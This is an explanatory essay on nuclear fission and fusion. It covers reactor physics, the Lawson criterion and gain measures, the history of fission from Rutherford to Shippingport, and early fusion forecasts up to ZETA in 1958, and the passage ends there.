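# Fission and fusion timelines: why fusion power has repeatedly missed its predicted dates

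## How fission and fusion work, and the steps from physics to a power plant

Nuclear fission and fusion both release energy from atomic nuclei. Fission splits a heavy nucleus, such as uranium-235, into lighter ones. Fusion joins light nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen. A single reaction of either kind releases around a million times more energy than a chemical reaction such as burning. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for fission in December 1938. A reactor ran in Chicago four years later, and commercial-scale power stations followed within twenty years of the discovery. Governments have pursued controlled fusion since the early 1950s, but no fusion plant supplies a grid yet, and all the predicted dates that have passed so far were missed.

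Physics explains some of the difference between fission and fusion timelines, but some of the argument about missed dates arises because words such as "breakeven" and "ignition" have several meanings. Whether a forecast was right can depend on which meaning is used.

### Fission and the chain reaction

A neutron has no electric charge, so the positive charge of a nucleus does not repel it. Even a slow neutron at room temperature can enter a uranium-235 nucleus and split it. Each split releases about 200 MeV (million electronvolts) of energy. It also releases an average of 2.5 neutrons, according to the MIT course notes *Reactor Operation Without Feedback Effects*. If enough of these neutrons split other nuclei, a chain reaction follows.

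A chain reaction is hard to sustain in natural uranium. In February 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed that slow neutrons split only the rare isotope uranium-235. The abundant isotope, uranium-238, needs neutrons above 1 MeV to split, and it absorbs many neutrons at intermediate energies, according to the Physics History Network's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*. Reactor designers therefore surround the uranium with a moderator, a light material such as graphite that slows neutrons through collisions.

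The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Below 1 the reaction dies out, at 1 it holds steady, and above 1 it grows by a factor of k in each generation. If k is 1.001, a thousand neutrons become 1,001 in the next generation. A neutron typically takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to cause its next fission, so ten thousand generations fit into one second, and 1.001 multiplied by itself ten thousand times is about 22,000. *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, a set of lecture notes from Brigham Young University, gives 117-fold growth in a second for a neutron lifetime about twice as long. Both rates are too fast for an operator or a motor to respond.

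Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons arrive late. About 0.65 per cent of fission neutrons come from the decay of fission fragments, on average some 12 seconds after the split. In MIT's example of 100,000 neutrons, the 650 late ones raise the average lifetime from 0.0001 to 0.079 seconds. With that longer lifetime, the reaction grows by only 1.2 per cent in a second at k = 1.001. But if k exceeds 1 by more than about 0.0065, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and the power rises uncontrollably.

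Enrico Fermi's first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium in Chicago, operated well inside that limit. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives its k as about 1.0006 with all the neutron absorbers removed. At that value, the intensity doubled roughly every minute, and an operator could hold it level by occasionally moving a cadmium strip a centimetre or two.

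The pile's builders could also measure how close they were to a self-sustaining reaction before they reached it, which matters a good deal for forecasting. As they added layers, they recorded the neutron intensity at the centre and divided the square of the pile's effective radius by it. The result fell from 390 at the fifteenth layer to 25 at the fifty-first and 9.5 at the fifty-fourth. On that trend it would reach zero at about the fifty-sixth layer, where the pile would become self-sustaining. The pile became self-sustaining as predicted. Earlier estimates had erred on the safe side. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official report on the atomic bomb project, the pile needed only three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimate.

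### Why fusion needs 100 million degrees

Atomic nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other more strongly the closer they come. To fuse, they must get through this barrier by quantum tunnelling, which becomes steeply more probable as the collision energy rises. Hydrogen nuclei have the lowest barrier because each carries a single charge. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, add that deuterium and tritium benefit from a resonance, which makes the effective target about 200 times larger than in an ordinary nuclear collision. Deuterium and helium-3, an often-mentioned alternative, have a target about six times smaller than deuterium and tritium, and reach it only at about four times the energy.

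The reaction is:

deuterium + tritium → helium-4 (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

Each deuterium-tritium reaction releases 17.6 MeV, and the neutron carries off about 80 per cent of it. The neutron has no charge, so it flies straight out of the fuel. A power plant must catch the neutrons in a surrounding blanket, turn their energy into heat, and use them to make new tritium from lithium, because tritium is almost absent from nature. Only the helium nucleus, which carries the remaining fifth of the energy, stays in the fuel and keeps it hot.

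An accelerator can easily give nuclei enough energy to fuse, but nuclei in a beam lose their speed much faster than they fuse (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*). Most researchers instead heat the whole fuel, so that its nuclei collide again and again until some of them fuse. The heated fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei.

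Physicists measure plasma temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV corresponds to 11.6 million degrees Celsius. Below 4.3 keV, or about 50 million degrees, a deuterium-tritium plasma radiates energy faster than the helium nuclei produced by fusion can replace it, no matter how dense or well insulated the plasma is. Real plasmas also lose heat in other ways, so magnetic machines aim for 10 to 20 keV, roughly 120 to 230 million degrees. By comparison, a neutron at room temperature, with an energy of about a fortieth of one electronvolt, can split uranium-235.

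### Confinement, the Lawson criterion and the triple product

No solid container can hold such a plasma, so researchers have developed two main ways to confine it without one. The first, magnetic confinement, relies on charged particles spiraling along magnetic field lines. The leading design is the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine in which a current through the plasma supplies part of the field. The plasma has an extremely low density and has to keep its heat for seconds.

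Inertial confinement squeezes a fuel pellet, usually with lasers, so quickly that it burns before it flies apart. The lasers either strike the pellet directly or heat a small metal enclosure around it, which then emits X-rays that heat the pellet. The pellet's outer surface blasts off, driving the rest inward, and a hot spot at the centre ignites. In a successful shot, the burn then spreads into the denser fuel around the hot spot. The laser pulse and compression take at least several billionths of a second, and the burn lasts well under one billionth.

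The same accounting applies to both. In 1955 John Lawson, a young engineer in Britain's fusion programme, set out to calculate what a reactor would need. According to ITER's *Lawson's magic formula*, an article from the international project that is building a very large tokamak in France, Lawson's colleagues were optimistic and he wanted to prove the matter to himself. A modern version of his argument starts from the rate of fusion. Two nuclei have to meet, so heating by helium nuclei rises with the square of the density n. The heat in the plasma is proportional to n times the temperature T, and it leaks away over the confinement time τ, the time in which the plasma would lose its heat if heating stopped. For the plasma to heat itself, the helium has to replace both the leak and the radiation. Dividing through by the density gives the condition:

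nτ = 3T ÷ (¼⟨σv⟩E − C√T)

Here ⟨σv⟩ is the reactivity, a measure of how readily nuclei fuse at temperature T; E is the 3.5 MeV of energy carried by the helium nucleus; and C√T accounts for energy lost as radiation. A plasma that reaches this value of nτ at the right temperature meets the Lawson criterion for ignition, and its own fusion reactions keep it hot.

Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product, nTτ, which magnetic fusion researchers use as a single score. For deuterium and tritium, the lowest value that gives ignition is about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, at 14 keV. At that temperature, a tokamak with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times fewer than the molecules in the same volume of air, needs a confinement time of about two seconds. That figure assumes a uniform, pure plasma; Wurzel and Hsu show that impurities and uneven profiles raise the requirement.

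The triple product is fusion's closest equivalent to Fermi's curve, but it is a looser guide. Density and confinement time can be traded against each other, but not against temperature. An experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States passed 10²¹, nominally enough for breakeven, but at 2.6 keV it was far too cold to get there. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) give this example in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* and advise readers to check the temperature behind any triple-product claim. They also warn in an earlier review that advocates of a concept sometimes substitute the pulse length for the confinement time, which can inflate the triple product.

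### From Q = 1 to net electricity

Scientific gain, Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel. Q = 1 is called scientific breakeven. Despite the name, a machine at Q = 1 still falls short of producing enough power to run itself.

Suppose a magnetic machine draws 100 megawatts of electricity for its heating systems. With a heating efficiency of 70 per cent, a typical value in Wurzel and Hsu, 70 megawatts reach the plasma. At Q = 1, the plasma adds 70 megawatts of fusion power. All 140 megawatts come out as heat, which turbines with an efficiency of 40 per cent turn into 56 megawatts of electricity. The plant is 44 megawatts short, even without counting the electricity needed for pumps and lighting.

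In general, the surplus for each unit of electricity drawn is:

0.4 × 0.7 × (Q + 1) − 1

The surplus power is zero at a Q of about 2.6. At Q = 10, the same machine would have a surplus of 208 megawatts for every 100 it drew. Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is that Q times the heating efficiency should be at least 10 for a practical plant. On conservative assumptions, that means a Q of about 20 for magnetic machines.

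Lasers waste far more of their electricity, so the required Q rises to about 100. In April 2025 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California, reached a Q of 4.13. Even with the 10 per cent laser efficiency that Wurzel and Hsu expect of a future plant, a shot with that Q would produce about 21 units of electricity for every 100 used.

A design could also produce surplus electricity with Q below 1. For example, Q = 0.5 could be enough if the design recovered 95 per cent of its output as electricity and heated its fuel with 90 per cent efficiency. An ordinary steam turbine could not recover that much, but the example shows that Q and net electricity are different measures, so a forecast of one cannot substitute for a forecast of the other.

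### The ladder of milestones

Between a first reaction and a useful power supply lie several events that forecasts often run together.

| Milestone | What has to happen | What can remain unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining chain reaction (fission) | k reaches 1 | Producing and removing useful amounts of heat |
| Scientific breakeven (fusion) | Q passes 1 | The machine may still consume far more electricity than it could generate |
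| Ignition (fusion) | The fuel's own reactions keep it hot enough to go on burning | Steady or rapidly repeated operation; turning the heat into electricity |
| Net electricity | The plant produces more electricity than the whole of it consumes | Running for months; supplying a grid |
| Demonstration plant | A first plant delivers net electricity to a grid | Cost, reliability and maintenance |
| Commercial plant | A customer buys one for the electricity it will sell | Building many more |
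| Large share of supply | Many plants together produce a stated fraction of a region's electricity | Nothing technical, though rivals may be cheaper |

For either technology, the early steps can be a long way from a working power plant. Fermi's pile passed k = 1 at a power of about half a watt, and its operators later stopped at 200 watts because they had no adequate radiation shielding. In fusion, energy gain is only part of the gap. Wurzel and Hsu treat it as one of three equally important requirements, alongside economics and social acceptance. They note that most private fusion companies have chosen designs that have performed less well so far because they expect them to be cheaper or easier for the public to accept.

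"Ignition" is the most troublesome of these terms. In magnetic fusion it means that the plasma needs no outside heating, which makes Q infinite. In laser fusion some researchers use it for a hot spot that sets off a spreading burn, but a 1997 review by the US National Academies defined it as more fusion energy out than laser energy in, or Q above 1. NIF achieved the spreading burn on 8 August 2021 and met the Academies' definition on 5 December 2022. A prediction of ignition at NIF by the end of 2021 was therefore right under the spreading-burn definition but wrong under the Academies' definition.

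"Gain" depends on which energy the fusion output is compared with. In 2021 experiments, the OMEGA laser at the University of Rochester achieved a "fuel gain" above 1, meaning that fusion released more energy than the hot spot contained. Q was 0.02 when measured against the energy of the laser.

The meaning of the Lawson criterion has changed. Lawson wanted to find the conditions for a useful reactor, and he put the necessary gain at 2, assuming that a plant could turn a third of its heat into useful energy. Most people now use his name for the conditions for ignition. Physics Today's *MIT tokamak Alcator C exceeds Lawson criterion* (1984) used it for a weaker condition, the minimum product of density and confinement time that any plasma must exceed to produce net power, whatever its temperature. A machine can exceed that minimum and still be much too cold to break even, but a newspaper reader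 in 1984 could reasonably have thought that fusion power had been achieved.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is checkable if people who disagree about fusion can agree on whether it came true once its date has passed. It must specify an event, a date, any conditions, and a degree of confidence.

A forecast should predict one specific step from physics to a power plant and say how to measure it. "Net electricity" is better than "fusion power", but it still leaves room for dispute. A plant might produce a surplus for ten seconds after using a week's electricity to cool its magnets, so the forecast should say over what period the surplus has to hold.

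Rafelski and Steinmetz, who are hostile to magnetic confinement, complain that its machines have remained "20 years away" from breakeven for more than half a century. A forecast of "20 years away" can be checked only if someone records the year it was made. Otherwise, the predicted date moves later each time the forecast is repeated.

Many forecasts hold only if something else happens first, such as a government paying for a particular machine. If the government never pays, the forecast no longer applies, and the forecaster deserves neither credit nor blame for the date. This defence is fair if the original forecast included the condition, but much weaker if the forecaster added it after the date had passed, since almost any miss can be excused that way.

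Forecasters are most likely to leave out how confident they are. Someone who gives a 60 per cent chance of a working plant by a certain year expects to be wrong four times in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence against them. If such forecasts were independent, the chance of ten misses out of ten would be about one in ten thousand. But fusion forecasts are not independent, because one unexpected difficulty in the plasma can make them all wrong, so a run of failures is weaker evidence than that figure implies, though still much stronger than a single miss.

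A forecast that met all these requirements might read: "If public funding stays above its present level, there is a 70 per cent chance that by 31 December 2045 a fusion plant will have sent more electricity to the grid than it drew, over thirty consecutive days."

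## Fission from idea to power station, 1933 to 1957

Scientists argued about atomic power for almost forty years before anyone discovered fission. They knew from radium, which stays slightly warmer than its surroundings, that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy. Early in the century the press was already telling readers that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world, according to *Nuclear Fission*, a history of what people expected from the atom (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986). Scientists disagreed about whether anyone could release that energy at will. By the 1930s many leading physicists doubted it, and most of their reasons were good.

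### "Moonshine" and the missing element

The best-known dismissal came in September 1933 from Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. He told the British Association that anyone who claimed to be able to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Herbert Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* gives the version that Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read in a newspaper, in which whoever talks about releasing atomic energy "on an industrial scale" is talking moonshine. This version is a much bolder forecast because it omits Rutherford's qualifier about present means and knowledge.

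Rutherford had compared the energy used with the energy released. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons, and each split released about 17 MeV. But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If each proton carried 1 MeV, the beam used about six million times as much energy as it released, and no plausible improvement to the accelerator could close that gap. Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, replied that it was "purely a matter of marksmanship". Most of the other scientists whom the Associated Press consulted sided with Rutherford. Niels Bohr went further in January 1936, saying that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions.

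Rutherford's qualifier had some substance, because he could say what would improve the prospects. In a lecture in January 1936 he said that the neutron opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce large numbers of slow neutrons using little energy. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had been more specific in 1934, when he said that "one is all set" if somebody finds a reaction that a neutron starts and that releases more neutrons.

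Szilard had reached the same idea on his own. He had fled Berlin in 1933, and he knew *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel in which scientists unlock atomic energy in 1933 and nations later fight with atomic bombs. He first took Rutherford a scheme that used charged particles. Alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford knew how rarely either collision succeeded, and Szilard told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. Neutrons were a better choice for the scheme. By his own account, Szilard was crossing a London street in the autumn of 1933 when he realised that an element which gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction.

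Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret. The principle was right, but much of the detail was wrong. The chain he described most fully alternated between carbon and beryllium, and it depended on particles made of two or more neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed. He favoured beryllium because physicists wrongly thought it was unstable and would readily give up neutrons. Knocking a neutron out of a beryllium nucleus takes about 1.7 MeV, so slow neutrons cannot do it, and fast ones lose energy at every step. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium, which he had picked because they are radioactive. He had no idea that they could split, and he cut the passage before the final version.

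Szilard wanted to test the elements one by one, but he found no British physicist keen to help. The light elements would have failed anyway, because freeing an extra neutron from a stable light nucleus always takes energy. But the heaviest nuclei contain more neutrons in proportion to their protons than medium-weight nuclei do, so when one breaks in half the pieces have neutrons to spare. Nobody was looking for a nucleus that broke in half. At the end of 1938 Szilard gave up on indium, his other candidate, and wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. A month later, after reading about fission, he cabled London to disregard the letter.

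In 1935, physicists had good reason to ignore Szilard's patent, because the machine it described could not work. But Szilard had already spent five years thinking about neutron chain reactions when uranium turned out to be the element he needed.

### An unexpected discovery

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium in 1934. They were splitting uranium nuclei without noticing, as were the teams in Berlin and Paris that followed them. Meitner and Frisch (1939) explained in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* that everyone had missed this because they assumed the products must be elements close to uranium, since experiments had only shown nuclei throwing off particles with one or two units of charge.

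In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were trying to separate what they took to be radium from irradiated uranium. They found that it behaved chemically as barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had stretched and split in two, like a drop of liquid. They estimated the energy released in two ways, from the mass that had disappeared and from the repulsion between the two fragments, and got about 200 MeV both times. Frisch detected such fragments on 13 January 1939.

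Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, contrasts fission with the neutrino and the Higgs boson, which theorists predicted long before anyone detected them. Badash and colleagues point out that physicists already knew the masses of nuclei well enough to calculate that splitting a heavy one would release energy. When Bohr heard about the discovery of fission, he struck his forehead and said that they had all been fools.

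The optimists had missed it too. They had mostly hoped to make known processes more efficient by building stronger accelerators, though one Berlin physicist hoped to do so by tapping lightning on a Swiss mountain. In January 1933 Karl Compton, the president of MIT, inspired the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force", but he was talking about accelerators. He was right that atomic power would come, but his reasons were no better than Rutherford's reasons for doubting it.

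### What scientists expected in 1939

Bohr carried the news of fission to the United States in January 1939, and American laboratories confirmed it within days. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons, if any, a splitting nucleus released. Nobody knew for about two months, and people's expectations depended largely on their temperament.

Szilard expected fission to lead to atomic bombs. On 25 January he wrote to the banker Lewis Strauss about them and about cheap radioactive materials for medicine, though he doubted that a nuclear power source would be profitable. That night John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his laboratory notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" Robert Oppenheimer at Berkeley first claimed to have proved that fission was impossible, but within minutes of seeing the evidence on an oscilloscope he was talking about power and bombs.

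Fermi, who had just moved to New York, thought a chain reaction unlikely. When Szilard asked him around 1 February to keep the research secret, he answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that when a colleague pressed Fermi for a number, he gave ten per cent. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) quotes Szilard's explanation that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. They may have disagreed less about how likely a chain reaction was than about how to act on that likelihood.

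Frisch argued that if uranium could sustain a chain reaction, the world's uranium deposits would not still be there. Around 1920 Rutherford had similarly reassured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet as old as Earth. The argument fails because most ores contain too little uranium and too much neutron-absorbing material to sustain a chain reaction. Natural chain reactions did occur some two billion years ago in deposits at Oklo in Gabon, when natural uranium contained more uranium-235 and groundwater slowed enough neutrons to set them off.

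In March and April, teams in New York and Paris settled the matter by finding that each fission released several neutrons. They estimated 2 and 3.5 respectively, and the true average is between the two. The Paris result was published on 22 April. By 26 April a British minister was asking the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure Belgian uranium, and on 29 April a conference in Berlin decided to gather all the uranium stocks in Germany.

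From then on the argument was mostly about bombs. Uranium-235, the isotope that slow neutrons split, makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. On 16 April Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that nobody could separate enough of it: "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham, published a paper on critical mass that summer because he too thought separating usable amounts was improbable. In London, George Thomson gave a power source an even chance and thought a bomb much less likely. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought a bomb could not be made.

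Even people who believed a bomb was possible overestimated its weight. Szilard wrote in March that it would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane but could go by boat. The letter he drafted for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt in August contained the same warning. Anderson notes that the letter described a chain reaction as "almost certain" and extremely powerful bombs as "less certain".

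Badash and colleagues conclude that most nuclear physicists in 1939 thought a weapon was possible in principle but too distant to concern them; if anyone built one, it would be the next generation. The evidence for who foresaw what is uneven. Some comes from letters and notebooks of the time, and some from memories collected decades after Hiroshima, when few physicists would have wanted to remember failing to foresee the bomb. Badash and colleagues trust the documents more, and by that evidence Dunning, Szilard and Oppenheimer showed foresight. Smyth, whose official account dates from 1945, also recalled that many scientists felt instinctively that atomic power might never arrive.

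The case against a bomb was that it would need too much uranium-235, with earlier estimates running to tons. In early 1940 Frisch and Peierls, by then working together in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms would be enough if the uranium-235 were pure, because fast neutrons could then sustain the chain reaction without a moderator. Their figure was about ten times too low, since a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 needs roughly 50 kilograms. Their conclusion still held, because a determined government could produce that amount and an aeroplane could carry it. Their memorandum revived the British work, which had nearly lapsed, and later the American project.

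### Measuring k before a reactor existed

A reactor that ran on natural uranium would avoid the separation problem and could also make plutonium, an alternative bomb material. It would work only if k, the multiplication factor, could exceed 1. Smyth writes that physicists had almost completed the theory by the end of 1941 but were unsure of the numbers to put into it. The quickest test would have been to build a full-size pile, but there was not enough pure uranium and graphite until the autumn of 1942. Fermi therefore devised a way to measure k in a pile too small to sustain a chain reaction.

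Fermi's team stacked graphite bricks into a square column, with lumps of uranium oxide spaced evenly through it, and placed a neutron source near the bottom. As neutrons spread up the column, some leaked out through the sides, some were absorbed, and some caused fissions that released more neutrons. Physicists called this an exponential experiment because the number of neutrons fell by the same fraction with each equal step in height. Fermi could calculate how fast the number would fall through leakage alone. A large enough pile of the same materials would sustain a chain reaction only if the measured fall was gentler than this, which meant that fission produced more neutrons than the materials absorbed.

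In its textbook form the calculation is:

k = 1 + M² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

Here a is the width of the column and b is the height over which the number of neutrons falls to about 37 per cent. M² measures how far a neutron travels between its release and its absorption; Fermi's published figures imply about 660 square centimetres for his graphite piles. In a column eight feet wide, b would be about 55 centimetres if k were exactly 1 and about 43 centimetres if k were 0.87, a difference a neutron detector could easily show.

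In the autumn of 1941, Fermi reported a neutron multiplication factor, k, of 0.87 from a column of graphite and uranium oxide at Columbia, eight feet square and eleven feet high. A self-sustaining chain reaction required a k of at least 1. Everyone involved agreed that purer materials and a better arrangement would raise k, but nobody could be certain of getting it past 1.

The first oxide contained 2 to 5 per cent impurities, many of them strong absorbers of neutrons. In May 1942 suppliers began to deliver oxide with less than 1 per cent, and k rose to about 0.98. Chemists then found that a single extraction with ether removed nearly all the remaining impurities. In July the team tested a column made with the new oxide and got a k of 1.007, according to Smyth, the first value above 1. Arthur Compton, Karl's brother and the head of the Chicago laboratory where Fermi now worked, had predicted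 on 1 July that k could reach between 1.04 and 1.05 with pure oxide and graphite if the builders pumped the air out of the pile.

Those few hundredths decided how big a pile had to be. Leakage matters less in a larger pile, and for a sphere the critical radius, at which fission just makes up for leakage, is:

R = πM ÷ √(k − 1)

With the same M², a pile with a k of 1.01 needs a radius of about 8 metres. At a k of 1.05, the radius is 3.6 metres and the pile needs about an eleventh as much material. Between mid-September and mid-November 1942, the Chicago team built and measured as many as sixteen small columns to find the best spacing and check each batch of uranium.

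They could then predict the size of a full-size pile. Fermi averaged the column results for the various materials in Chicago Pile-1, giving more weight to those near the centre. His average implies a critical radius of about 367 centimetres. The pile became self-sustaining at an effective radius of about 355 centimetres, so the estimate from the small columns was about 3 per cent too high. Six tons of uranium metal, which performed better than oxide, had helped to bring the average k to about 1.054. The builders had wrapped the pile in a square balloon, made by Goodyear, in case they had to remove the air, but they never needed to.

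The last steps went largely as predicted. The builders had counted neutrons as the pile grew, so they knew that the 57th layer would be enough for a chain reaction. Anderson's shift laid it on the night of 1 December. Fermi had made Anderson promise to lock the control rods in place and go to bed. The next day Fermi had the last rod drawn out in stages. He used a pocket slide rule to predict the neutron count for each stage and checked the prediction before going on. By the final stage he was quite certain that the pile would run.

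### The wartime project and Hanford

The American government was slow to fund fission research. In 1939 the US Navy offered $1,500. In early 1940 the military provided $6,000, largely for graphite, and Fermi's group received $40,000 that November. On 6 December 1941, the day before Pearl Harbor, officials announced an all-out effort. This became the Manhattan Project, which had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or more than $30 billion in today's money. At its peak in mid-1944 it employed nearly 130,000 people, about two thirds of them construction workers. Bohr had been close to right about the effort a bomb would take, but he had not expected any country to make that effort.

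Most of the money went on factories for separating uranium-235 and reactors for making plutonium. Crawford Greenewalt, an executive of the chemical company du Pont, was among the 42 people who watched the Chicago pile start, and the sight persuaded him that du Pont should build the production reactors. Anderson recalls that many of the Chicago scientists doubted the company could build them. Greenewalt told Anderson that du Pont had completed $750 million of construction in about two years. The project's own accounts give a smaller sum, about $390 million, for the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State.

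The first Hanford reactor started in September 1944. Its designers intended it to run at 250 megawatts of heat, more than a million times the 200 watts at which Fermi had stopped. It shut itself down within a day because enough xenon-135 had built up to push k below 1. Xenon-135 forms when one of the products of fission decays, and it absorbs slow neutrons more strongly than any other known nucleus. The Chicago pile had run at far too low a power to reveal the problem. But Du Pont's engineers had insisted on 2,004 fuel channels when the physicists had asked for about 1,500, and filling the spare channels with uranium raised k enough to overcome the xenon.

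Hanford shows the limits of extrapolating from k. Physicists could use the small columns to predict when a pile would start, but not what would happen inside it after hours at high power. The Hanford reactor recovered because its builders had left a generous margin for unforeseen problems.

### From reactors to power stations

The government built the Hanford reactors to make plutonium, so they generated no electricity. River water carried away their large heat output but stayed too cool to drive a turbine. A power reactor had to run much hotter, and its fuel, metal casings and coolant had to withstand intense radiation.

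On 7 December 1948 David Lilienthal, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that an atomic plant might be producing electricity within three years, and that such plants would supply "a sizable percentage" of electricity within twenty (*Atom Electricity in Three Years?*, Gisborne Herald, 1948). The Experimental Breeder Reactor I in Idaho lit four light bulbs on 20 December 1951, thirteen days after the three years were up. His agency had been planning that reactor, so his forecast was partly based on its own schedule.

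The Soviet Union connected a reactor at Obninsk, near Moscow, to a grid in June 1954. The reactor produced about 5 megawatts of electricity, enough for a small town. Britain followed in August 1956 with Calder Hall, whose reactors each supplied tens of megawatts, though they were built mainly to make plutonium for weapons. The 60-megawatt plant at Shippingport in Pennsylvania began supplying power in December 1957. It was the first large American plant built solely for civilian electricity, and its water-cooled design came from the navy's reactor programme.

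| Step | Date | Time since the discovery of fission | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | – | – |
| Measurement of secondary neutrons | March 1939 | 3 months | 3 months |
| k above 1 in a small test column | July 1942 | 3 years 7 months | 3 years 4 months |
| First self-sustaining reactor (Chicago) | December 1942 | 4 years | 5 months |
| First large production reactor (Hanford) | September 1944 | 5 years 9 months | 1 year 9 months |
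| First usable electricity (Idaho) | December 1951 | 13 years | 7 years 3 months |
| First supply to a grid (Obninsk) | June 1954 | 15 years 6 months | 2 years 6 months |
| First commercial-scale station (Calder Hall) | August 1956 | 17 years 8 months | 2 years 2 months |
| First large US civilian station (Shippingport) | December 1957 | 19 years | 1 year 4 months |

Fission went from discovery to a working reactor in four years, but another eleven and a half years passed before a reactor supplied a grid. The longest gap between milestones, from 1944 to 1951, reflects priorities as much as difficulty, because the United States mainly wanted reactors for weapons in those years. The war had sped up the work that led to Hanford, but the arms race probably delayed the use of reactors for electricity after that.

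### Forecasts before and after k

Before December 1938 the pessimists generally had the better arguments. They had measured how inefficient the known reactions were, and nobody could point to a better one. Rutherford's statement was true when he made it, but it was a poor guide to the next ten years because it depended on what was then known, and he could not estimate how soon that would change. Even a careful expert in 1937 could not have known that the discovery of fission was a year away, because there was no quantity to track that would have shown it approaching.

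Once Fermi could measure k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, the physicists knew how far they were from the value needed for a chain reaction. They also knew that purer materials would bring them closer. In the autumn of 1941 none of them would promise that k could exceed 1. By July 1942 they had achieved a value above 1, and by December they could predict the layer of graphite at which the pile would start.

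Their forecasts improved much less on matters that k did not measure. In December 1940 the Oxford physicist Franz Simon estimated that a plant to separate a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost £5 million, then about $20 million, according to the Physics History Network. The American plant, which used the same method, gaseous diffusion, cost about $500 million. Lilienthal's twenty-year forecast also failed, since nuclear plants supplied only about 1 per cent of American electricity in 1968.

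## What fusion forecasters predicted, and what happened

In the 1950s, people had good reasons to expect fusion power soon. The United States exploded its first fission bomb in 1945 and its first hydrogen bomb, which burns fusion fuel, only seven years later. Fission took less than twelve years to go from Fermi's pile to the first reactor that supplied a grid. Anyone who expected controlled fusion to develop at the same pace would have predicted a fusion power station in the 1960s.

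### Bhabha's twenty years

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha openly compared fusion with fission in August 1955, when he opened a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. His words appear in a commemorative booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008). He argued that the hydrogen bomb had shown that fusion releases energy, and that nothing in basic science ruled out a controlled version. He said the technical problems were formidable, but that less than fifteen years had passed since Fermi built the first fission reactor. He predicted that within two decades scientists would find "a method" of controlling the release of fusion energy, and that this would solve the world's energy problem forever.

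The analogy had a weakness, because physicists achieved a controlled fission reaction in 1942, before they built a fission bomb, but they built a fusion bomb before they could control fusion. The hydrogen bomb avoided the hardest part of the problem. It uses a fission bomb to compress and heat its fuel, which has to hold together only for an instant. The 1952 test proved that the fuel would burn, but physicists learned very little from it about how to keep a thin plasma hot for seconds inside a machine.

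Other people at the conference were more careful. Two days after Bhabha's speech, John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic laboratory at Harwell, told reporters that nobody could forecast when fusion power would arrive, according to The Press' *Harnessing H-Power* (1955). His colleague John Dunworth pointed to the difficulty of combining the temperatures fusion needs with ordinary materials. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called the problem "unprecedented in difficulty" and declined to give a date, according to Papers Past's *Harnessing H-Power*. People still quote Bhabha's forecast but rarely mention these more cautious statements.

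Whether Bhabha was wrong depends on what he meant by "a method". According to an IAEA web page, his prediction came true "in some sense", because within twenty years tokamaks had held a plasma at 1 keV and produced neutrons. That reading is generous, since a plasma at 1 keV is far too cold to keep itself hot by fusion, and no such machine could have solved anyone's energy problem. Bhabha himself applied the forecast to generating electricity, and in 1958 he stuck to twenty years from 1955, according to Time's *Monster Conference*. He answered "Twenty minus two" when a reporter asked him at about that time how long the work would now take, according to a story in Modern Power Systems.

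### ZETA and the forecasts of 1958

In January 1958 Harwell showed the press ZETA, a ring-shaped machine that had produced neutrons from hot deuterium. Cockcroft said he was 90 per cent certain that at least some of them came from thermonuclear fusion. This time he also estimated how long fusion power would take. "It couldn't possibly be less than ten years," he said in Time's *Toward H-Power*. He thought it might take as long as 50, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess.

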